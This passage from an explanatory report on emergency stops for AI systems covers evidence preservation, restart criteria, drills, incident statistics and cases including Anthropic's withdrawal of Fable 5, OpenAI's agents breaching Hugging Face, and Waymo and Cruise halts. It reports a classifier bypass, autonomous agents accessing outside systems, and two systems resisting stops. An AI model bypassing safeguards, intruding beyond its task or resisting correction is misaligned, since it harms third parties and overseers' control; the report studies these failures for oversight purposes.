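| The agent's files | Documents and code as they stood at that moment | Running programs, and files outside the chosen folder |
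| The whole machine | Files, memory and running programs | Everything at other companies |

Storage limits leave further gaps. By default, an agent called Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and leaves out files larger than 10 megabytes. A busy agent could overwrite the relevant checkpoint before anyone noticed a problem.

To reduce the conflict between stopping quickly and keeping evidence, the shop can first withdraw the payment credential, which stops the refunds within seconds. It can then cut the machine's network connection, copy the memory and disk while the machine is still running, and end the program last. Investigators should open the copy on an isolated machine without working credentials, because a copy that includes running programs could start the agent again. If the agent is still causing harm through some other route, the shop should cut the power and accept the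 loss of evidence.

Logs sent continuously to a separate system before the emergency are better protection, because a stop can't erase them. They need to include the model version, instructions, settings and every tool response. The weights alone may not reproduce a failure, because a model's outputs are partly random and outside services may respond differently the next time. The shop normally can't save the weights itself, so it should ask the developer to keep that exact version of the model until the investigation ends.

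### What should permit a restart

The investigation must find the fault and trace what it affected. Suppose the agent had stored a note telling it to approve kettle complaints without a photograph. Deleting the note would stop the agent from repeating that mistake, but other agents may have copied the note, and staff may have written templates based on the agent's past decisions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) requires anyone who claims a system has recovered to identify everything the fault affected, test whether any of its influence remains, and disclose what nobody could inspect.

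Carlucci and colleagues set restart conditions for the safeguards as well as the agent. If an agent did damage because its safeguards were too weak, they require an audit of everything it did during that period, repair of the harm, and proof that the new safeguards match the agent's demonstrated abilities. If it simply acted faster than its overseers could respond, the developer must change the design to prevent a recurrence. O'Brien and colleagues add testing by outsiders and set an extremely high standard for restarting a model capable of catastrophe. Anthropic's staged return of Fable 5, one of the two models it withdrew in June 2026, partly followed this pattern because the company first trained a filter to block the known bypass.

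For the refund agent, the manager could require five things before allowing a restart:

- Investigators can reproduce the failure in an isolated copy, and it no longer happens after the repair.
- All 400 tasks have a final status that matches the payment company's records.
- The stop works on the repaired version.
- The monitors work with the model that will actually run.
- Someone who isn't responsible for the refund desk's costs has approved the restart.

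Investigators may never reproduce some failures. In those cases, the shop could restart the agent with less authority until there is better evidence, for example by letting it draft refunds that a person must approve.

Restarting in stages limits the damage if the repair is wrong, but each stage must last long enough to reveal a problem. If the agent makes n decisions without an error, its highest plausible error rate is about 3/n, according to a common statistical rule that uses 95 per cent confidence. Suppose the agent first handles 1 per cent of complaints, or 20 an hour. After 15 hours and 300 correct decisions, its true error rate could still be 1 per cent, which would mean 20 wrong decisions an hour at full volume. Another 15 hours at 10 per cent of complaints would add 3,000 decisions and, if all were correct, lower the highest plausible error rate to about 0.1 per cent.

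The rule is reliable only if the trial cases resemble later ones. It is little help with a fault that appears only during a Saturday-night update, so the shop has to recreate those conditions in its trials.

Operators need a separate plan for clearing the backlog. A six-hour stop leaves up to 12,000 complaints waiting. If the restarted agent can handle 2,500 an hour while 2,000 new ones arrive each hour, clearing the backlog will take up to 24 hours. Releasing the backlog faster could trip the limit of 60 refunds a minute and stop the agent again.

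### Rehearsing the whole procedure

A test that ends when the agent stops misses most of this procedure. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff for likely events, severe events and problems nobody has identified yet. In one of their scenarios, which would make a good drill, about 15 per cent of a model's answers stop matching the questions at one in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users. By five, the security team suspects a hack, the chief executive is asleep, and the team leader has to decide whether to shut the model down.

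In a real company, the drill would show whether the team leader had that authority, which developers' published safety policies often leave unclear.

The shop could run its drill on a copy of the agent with test payments and planted difficulties, such as a credential that remains valid after the stop, an unavailable second supplier, and the absence of half the fallback team. Because of Khan's results, the drill should include an abrupt kill as well as an orderly pause. Staff should time each step and count the tasks they could not classify, the duplicate payments after the restart, and the complaints the fallback handled in an hour. A separate group should then try to explain the planted fault using only the evidence the first group saved.

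A copy can't show how real customers or busy suppliers would react. The shop can learn more by stopping the live agent for a small share of complaints during working hours, with staff ready to take over. One shop's traffic wouldn't strain the suppliers, so testing whether they could absorb a large competitor's customers would need a joint exercise.

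## What happened when AI systems were stopped in a hurry?

Between December 2025 and July 2026, three companies had to stop AI systems at short notice. Anthropic withdrew two models because the United States government restricted who could use them. Hugging Face shut out an intruder without knowing it was dealing with OpenAI's test agents. Waymo suspended its San Francisco robotaxi service after many of its cars had already stopped in the road.

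### Four days from release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help with a cyberattack.

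By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of every company's leading models worried him, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

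Accounts of the next few hours conflict. Officials say they tried to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that this effort lasted about 24 hours and quotes an official who called export controls "a last resort". But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government considered Fable a security threat. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. These accounts come mostly from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute.

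Herrera and Nolan report that the government would also have accepted a fix. Ninety minutes was hardly enough time to make one, and Anthropic did not announce a fix until 30 June.

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were still online when the deadline passed. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing the export controls at 5:21 p.m. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that Anthropic posted the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m. At 9:26 p.m., Amazon's cloud service, AWS, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

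The stop therefore came about four and a half hours after the letter. A developer can usually block a model on its own service within minutes, so most of that time probably went on interpreting the order, talking to officials and coordinating with other companies.

### Why a ban on foreigners removed the models for everyone

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to a "foreign person" anywhere. It did not tell the company to cut off Americans. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Unlike a permission with a sunset clause, this restriction would continue until the government ended it.

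The ban applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have separated Anthropic's users by nationality, since it would have missed, for example, a French student in Boston. To be sure of complying, the company withdrew both models from everyone.

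Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the result a global kill switch. He considers a narrower control on only the models' weights, under which ordinary users could have kept their access because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. But such a control might have locked out foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. The actual order also covered the company's foreign employees, so it may have slowed the repair the government wanted.

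The legal basis was also in doubt. The Commerce Department relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, which an export-control expert told the Miami Herald it had never used. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department also cited a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

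Harvard Law Review doubts that letting people use a model online "releases" its technology, because users never see the weights or code. The government could reply that users can train another model on the answers to copy some of the original's abilities, which Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing. But export rules do not usually treat the possibility of such copying as a release. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

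### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Rozenshtein summarizes the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that users could bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the government asked Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it, and Anthropic refused. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

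Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan describe an earlier dispute over the Pentagon's use of the company's models. They also cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. This history helps explain why officials reacted so strongly to Amazon's finding, but it also gave critics a reason to suspect the order was a punishment.

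Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company considered the bypass minor. The government had given Anthropic the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few simple vulnerabilities. Anthropic also argued that all models have such gaps, so applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

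Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending a system normally ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

Anthropic later tested the findings on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to stop an attacker from using this technique, because other models remained available. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. A more determined attacker might have obtained more.

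Officials did not have these results on 12 June. If they believed that Fable could enable a serious cyberattack within hours, they had a reason not to wait. Acting without such results is easier to defend when the stop is short. But the two sides had no agreed test for deciding when the models could return, so the stop, which officials wanted in place within 90 minutes, lasted for weeks.

### What the withdrawal did to customers

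Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. The withdrawal was easier to absorb than the loss of a model that businesses had relied on for a year, because people had used Fable for less than four days and Anthropic's older models stayed online.

GitHub (2026) began adding Fable to Copilot, its coding assistant, on 9 June. It suspended the model on 12 June and apologised for the disruption, while other Claude models continued to work. Many of Copilot's business customers had probably not started using Fable, because the rollout was gradual and an administrator had to switch it on first.

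Companies that pass customers' requests on to AI models responded in different ways. Optimizely returned a clear error to programs that requested Fable by name and advised customers to choose another model. Its automatic routing skipped Fable. Requests for Fable failed at Netlify, which hosts websites. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify posted its first notice more than seven hours after Anthropic's. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, although Fable was still unavailable.

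Cosmic, which runs a content platform, automatically moved its customers' agents to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* claims that this caused no downtime. The agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable returned unless customers changed them back.

An error like Optimizely's would stop the online shop's refund agent until somebody chose another model. An automatic switch like Cosmic's would let the agent keep processing refunds, but with a model that the shop might never have tested on its refund policy. The automatic switch was reasonable here because the order concerned two particular models, not a fault in the agents' instructions.

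### Nineteen days to restore Fable

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks ended on Tuesday 16 June without a deal. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no current model can meet this standard.

The first users regained access on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a second letter from Lutnick that let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense because the government could approve Mythos users by name, while Fable was open to the public.

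The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anthropic promised to restore it on the AWS, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible, and continued talks with the government about wider access to Mythos.

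Anthropic says the new classifier it trained before Fable's return blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so customers got back a slightly less useful model.

Anthropic reports that American government testers agreed both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. But the new classifier targets a known technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others. Any of these could restart the argument over whether a bypass is serious enough to justify a withdrawal.

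Anthropic is therefore drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose to score each bypass on four points:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people can discover it

If Anthropic's evidence is right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point because weaker models produced the same results. It might score high on the third because it amounted to asking the model to repair some code. A common scale would make such disagreements easier to see, but a government and a developer could still weigh the four scores differently.

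### Hugging Face cut off an unknown attacker

Hugging Face announced the July break-in five days after it began, without knowing who was behind it. It could still protect itself by revoking the credentials the intruder was using.

The intruder's behaviour gave few clues about its owner. The agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It explored what it could do and behaved somewhat cautiously. A criminal might have demanded a ransom or tried to sell stolen data, but these agents had no reason to do either.

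Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference to reconstruct how the company connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Until then, Hugging Face had not identified its attacker, and OpenAI did not know that the agents it was investigating had attacked Hugging Face.

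Revoking the credentials protected Hugging Face but could not stop the agents, which ran on OpenAI's machines. The agents had also accessed systems at other organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a 29 July update, OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike, a security company, and other advisers were helping it check what the agents had done on its own network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere.

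According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was a research model it used only internally. No customers lost a product when OpenAI shut it down, yet stopping it and the related versions took ten days, far longer than Anthropic needed to withdraw Fable from millions of people. Anthropic knew which two models to withdraw and which companies served them, while OpenAI had to search its research systems for runs and model versions that its first stop had missed. A commercial service with many users can therefore be easier to stop than an internal experiment with poor records.

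OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a plan to centralise the company's incident response. OpenAI traced the warning signs back to May, and a single team might have connected them if staff had known which observations to send it.

The outside review does little to show how well OpenAI stopped its agents. METR and Redwood's 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together, and OpenAI asked them to study events only up to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the detection, tracing and shutdown therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

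### How a robotaxi makes itself safe

A robotaxi has no driver to take over when something fails, so it has to bring itself to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which engineers call a minimal-risk condition. If a sensor fails on a quiet street, for example, the car might pull over to the kerb, switch on its hazard lights and send a request for help.

A robotaxi's version of a safe state is called the minimal-risk condition. The best place to stop depends on the surroundings. A car with failing brakes may have to stop as soon as it can, even in a traffic lane, while one that is only unsure about a traffic light should usually clear the junction first.

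Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, has argued for four years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also asks what a robotaxi does while it waits for remote assistance. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal-risk condition, he would classify it as level 4, meaning it can handle its own failures within its operating area. He distinguishes this from a car that simply pauses. A car that freezes in a junction until a remote worker replies still depends on a human.

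### Waymo's cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco. The outage began at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). It affected 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out traffic lights. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that blinked their hazard lights and stopped before crossing. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them.

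Nobody had ordered these cars to stop. Waymo programs them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car will sometimes request a remote check before it proceeds. Waymo told Bloomberg that its cars successfully crossed 7,000 dark signals that day (*Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). The checks became a problem when many cars requested them at once, and Waymo later acknowledged that the surge had delayed its responses.

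Such a delay can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. A single car asking for help waits a few seconds, but if 200 cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits about ten minutes. Meanwhile, it may block other robotaxis, which then ask for help too. If the mobile network is failing, some requests may not arrive at all.

Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis in the city and suspended its service that evening, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The suspension prevented new trips, but stranded cars still had to drive away or be moved. Axios warns that in an earthquake or a major fire, hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency vehicles.

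Friedman (2025) reports in *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* that service resumed on the afternoon of 21 December. The utility was still restoring power the next day. Waymo promised to update its fleet's software to handle outages better. Cars that ask for fewer checks are less likely to freeze at the same time, but they have to make more of the difficult decisions alone.

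### When pulling over was the wrong stop

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the collision. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over is often the right way to reach a minimal-risk condition, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

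On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. It gave several reasons, including that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. The company could still test its cars in California with a human behind the wheel. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide.

A permit suspension removes a company's authority to operate, but the company still has to retrieve its cars. Cruise could return its working vehicles to their depots in an orderly way, whereas Waymo had to deal with stopped cars during a blackout. But Cruise's interruption lasted far longer, because repairing the software could not restore the regulator's trust. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never resumed its driverless service.

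### The times compared

| Case | From first sign to decision | From decision to halt | Return of service | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About a day from Jassy's call to the Commerce letter | About four and a half hours | 14 days for the first Mythos users, 19 for Fable | A stop can last for weeks if nobody has agreed what would end it |
| Hugging Face's defence | At most five days from the break-in to the public announcement | Hugging Face had cut off access before OpenAI asked | Not applicable, as Hugging Face was removing an intruder | A victim can protect itself without finding the source, but cannot stop the source |
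| OpenAI's agents | Eight days from the break-in to the alarm, then five and a half hours | Ten days to find and stop every version | Not applicable, as the main model had no customers | Finding every running copy can take longer than deciding to stop |
| Waymo | Several hours from the power cut to the suspension | Many cars had already stopped themselves | The following afternoon | A precaution that suits one car can block a city when many cars take it together |
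| Cruise | 22 days from the crash to the permit suspension | Two more days to a nationwide pause | Never, for the driverless service | A car needs to know what is around it before it moves to a "safer" place |

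## How often are harmful AI systems stopped, and how ready are organisations?

Each of these cases ended in some kind of halt, which is unusual among recorded AI harms. Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. The figure depends on what he counted as a stop and on which incidents people report.

### What Perez counted

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. The database lists alleged harms and near misses that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez used the May 2026 version, which held 1,480 incidents, and developed his questions on 80 of them. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then sorted the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, both read the same summary and up to eight reports.

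They first excluded 187 incidents in which the AI system was not central to the harm, leaving 1,213. They then asked what, if anything, had stopped the system in each remaining incident.

| What stopped the system | Explanation or example | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical cutoff | A mechanism inside the system halts it in real time | 32 |
| Private decision | Microsoft withdraws its chatbot Tay within a day of its racist posts | 76 |
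| Infrastructure cutoff | A platform or cloud company cuts the system off | 34 |
| Court order | A Brazilian court halts facial recognition in São Paulo's metro | 41 |
| Government order | California suspends Pony.ai's permit for driverless tests | 58 |
| Nothing | The system keeps running, or the harm runs its course | 972 |

Technical cutoffs, which are closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, account for only 13 per cent of the 241 stops. In the rest, a company, court or agency intervened.

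Finally, the models sorted incidents by whether a stop was available and used, available but not used, possible but absent, or impossible even in principle. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had an available stop that nobody used, and in the other 632 a stop was possible but absent. Perez classed the missing element as legal or institutional authority in 506 of those 632, and as technology in the other 126. No incident fell into the "impossible" category. That may mainly reflect how broadly he defined "possible", since he included stops that depended on technology nobody had yet built.

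### What modest agreement does to the results

The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the retained incidents, and on feasibility in about 60 per cent. Some of this agreement is luck. If most incidents involve no stop, two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

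A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, which imply chance agreement of about 63 and 41 per cent respectively. Kappa for what stopped the system had reached 0.77 in his last trial, so the trial was a poor guide to agreement on the full set.

Perez settled the disagreements using his own judgement and six fixed rules. Where neither applied, he chose the answer least helpful to his argument, such as counting a stop when the models disagreed about whether one had happened. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the no-stop share to about 86 per cent. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, it was 82.6 per cent. The 80 per cent figure therefore depends little on how the disagreements were settled.

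The feasibility results are less reliable because, in 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop, the models differed on whether a stop was "available but not used" or "possible but absent". Both labels fit a company that could have switched off its own system but had no duty to do so.

Perez fixed the questions before coding began. He registered the rules for settling disagreements later, after both models had finished and he had looked at their disagreements on 200 incidents, but before he applied the rules to the whole set. This is better than choosing the rules after seeing the results, but weaker than fixing everything at the start.

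Checking one model against another also misses any mistake that both make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially the more accurate models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, but its sample was too small to be conclusive. When Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which his two coders had agreed, he changed five. He had picked hard cases, so the error rate across the whole set is probably lower. If a system was shut down but the news reports don't mention it, both models will answer "no stop", and their agreement will seem to confirm the wrong answer.

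### Which incidents reach the database

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a harm enters an incident database only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI was involved, keeps a record and reports it, and the database then picks up the report. Sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers is most likely to be included.

The database may undercount successful stops because a malfunction that is stopped early may never be reported. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 AI systems malfunction and their operators promptly stop half of them. If one in ten of the stopped cases becomes public, and four in ten of the others, the database will hold 50 stopped cases and 200 unstopped ones. It will then show that 80 per cent of the systems were not stopped, when the true figure is 50 per cent. The actual reporting rates are unknown. The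 database includes near misses, which capture some successful stops, but it doesn't label them consistently.

The database can also miss stops that happen long after an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes one prolific contributor who stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when time ran out. A short notice three months later that a company had withdrawn the product could easily be left out.

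Incident databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents. If a small shop's AI refund agent overpaid customers for a year, the incident would probably never appear in them.

### When there was nothing left to stop

Many of the 972 incidents were over before anyone could have intervened. In 2016, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and minor bruising, and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez codes the incident as no stop, because under his rules a withdrawal after the harm is complete doesn't count.

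That rule is hard to apply consistently. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and Perez counts the suspension as a stop. The suspension protected other pedestrians, but the mall's decision also protected other children.

Having no way to stop a system matters more when the harm continues. American courts used the COMPAS algorithm, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for years after journalists and litigants had documented its errors and racial skew. Perez found that no institution had a structure for reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it. COMPAS and the mall robot each count once towards the 80 per cent, so the figure does not reflect how long each harm lasted.

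Perez asked whether a stop was feasible, not whether it would have been worthwhile. Withdrawing a chatbot used by millions because it gave one defamatory answer might do more harm than good. The 80 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often a necessary stop failed to happen. To measure that, researchers would also need to record whether the harm was continuing, how much of it a stop would have prevented, and what downsides the stop would have had.

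### Missing authority or missing technology

Perez claims that the law is usually what is missing, but how often this is true varies sharply with the kind of harm. The last row of the table overlaps with the others.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
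| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Autonomous systems, any harm | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The high shares in the first three rows depend heavily on one coding rule. Perez instructed the models to attribute harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, to a legal gap. He reasoned that the main things missing were a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. But he also acknowledged in the instructions that nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand, which would be a reason to call the gap technical.

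Perez tested the rule by reversing the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement. The legal share fell from 80 per cent to 77 or 68 per cent, depending on where he moved them. This test understates the rule's effect, because the models had already applied the rule themselves. Claude cited it in 331 of the 506 legal cases and Codex in 322. At least one model cited it in 404 cases, and both did in 249. Excluding the 404 leaves 102 legal gaps and 126 technical ones, a legal share of 45 per cent. Excluding only the 249 gives 67 per cent. These aren't better estimates, because either model might have reached the same answer without the rule, but they show that the overall legal majority depends largely on how one classifies deepfakes and similar content.

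"Authority missing" often means that nobody could force the operator to stop, even though the operator could have done so voluntarily. The online shop, for example, can switch off its refund agent at any time. There would be a legal gap, in Perez's sense, if the shop refused and no customer, court or regulator could force it to.

The finding on physical harm depends less on the deepfake rule, but it comes from only 64 incidents and a breakdown that Perez had not planned. Of the 51 technical gaps, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. There is even less evidence on autonomous systems, which Perez defines as anything that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars. Of the 30 technical gaps in that group, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, too few to support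 firm conclusions about agents that handle refunds.

Operators and authorities stopped autonomous systems in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for systems with no autonomy. Perez can't say why the rates differ, but one possibility is that regulators can suspend the permits robotaxis need. He also warns that the models were less reliable at judging a system's autonomy than at identifying what had stopped it.

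Systems resisted being stopped in only two of the 1,213 incidents. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept inserting the same political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The data are from May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why another study found far more withdrawals

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the same database and found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5 per cent of 480 incidents, compared with Perez's figure of 20 per cent for stops.

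Much of the difference comes from the choice of incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues covered only 2020 to 2026 and left out malicious misuse, pure misinformation, scams and impersonation. A fraudster's deepfake rarely has an operator who might recall it, so leaving out such cases raises the share of incidents that end in a withdrawal.

They also counted different events. Most of the withdrawals came after the harm and under outside pressure, so Perez's rules would exclude many of them. Both results could be roughly right if people seldom interrupt harm while it is happening but often withdraw the system later.

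The higher figure is also uncertain because it relies on an automated search for words such as "recall", "suspension" and "shutdown" to identify withdrawals. This search may also pick up articles in which campaigners only demand a suspension. Mumtaz and colleagues have not yet checked their coding against expert judgements.

Mumtaz and colleagues found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings brought the rest to light. Problems that companies found and fixed privately are probably missing, so the true share is likely higher. They also report that monitoring at least partly met the European Union's standard in 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents, against 5.3 per cent of the others. But that comparison is partly circular, because they treated the way an incident came to light as evidence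 of whether monitoring existed.

### What agent makers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agent products on the market at the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of them. Four others could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The remaining six fall into neither group.

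Staufer and colleagues read public documents and explored some products through demos, but did not test whether the stops worked. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments. The entries may therefore omit stops that companies haven't documented and include stops that don't work.

On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A shop using such a platform would have to halt its stock-ordering agent to stop its refund agent. Two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and one from Browser Use, gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun. Twelve of the 30 products offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit, so their users might not learn in time that they had a reason to stop the agent.

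### Written procedures and tested ones

Organisations also need people who know when and how to use a stop button. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in these and related fields in 2026. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12 per cent said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39 per cent did not know whether there was a documented process, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). That leaves about 49 per cent whose organisations had no such process or did not test it regularly.

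These answers come from individuals, and an auditor who doesn't know the procedure may have a colleague who does. ISACA also sells AI courses and credentials, so it has some interest in showing that organisations are unprepared.

Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, has a more direct commercial interest in the results of its survey. ITPro reports that 79 per cent of the 459 respondents, who worked in security and compliance, had no tested capability to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 per cent and concluded that the gap was widening, but the gap may already have been larger than it thought. Still, the two surveys asked different questions, and both found tested procedures in only a minority of organisations.

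ISACA also asked how quickly organisations could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 56 per cent of respondents did not know. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 32 per cent believed they could do it within an hour and 7 per cent expected it to take longer. Among European respondents, ISACA found that 59 per cent did not know and 21 per cent said half an hour or less.

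At least 20 per cent of all respondents said an hour without having a regularly tested process, even if everyone who had one was among the 32 per cent who gave that answer. Their estimates may be right, but they haven't regularly practised the procedure. An hour would also be too slow for the faulty refund agent, which would pay out £480,000 in that time.

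## What do the laws in force require?

Few organisations have a legal duty to keep a working stop for their AI systems. Perez lists eight countries that had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, including the United Kingdom, Canada and India. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, makes the companies that sell and use certain systems responsible for stopping them, and it lets regulators order systems off the market. But the companies' duties don't begin until December 2027.

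### Who must stop a system under the EU AI Act

These duties cover high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and fall under the Act's Annex I. Others do sensitive tasks listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the online shop could use one in France without a stop button.

Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. The provider may be a software firm whose product runs on another developer's model.

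| Article | Who acts | When | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
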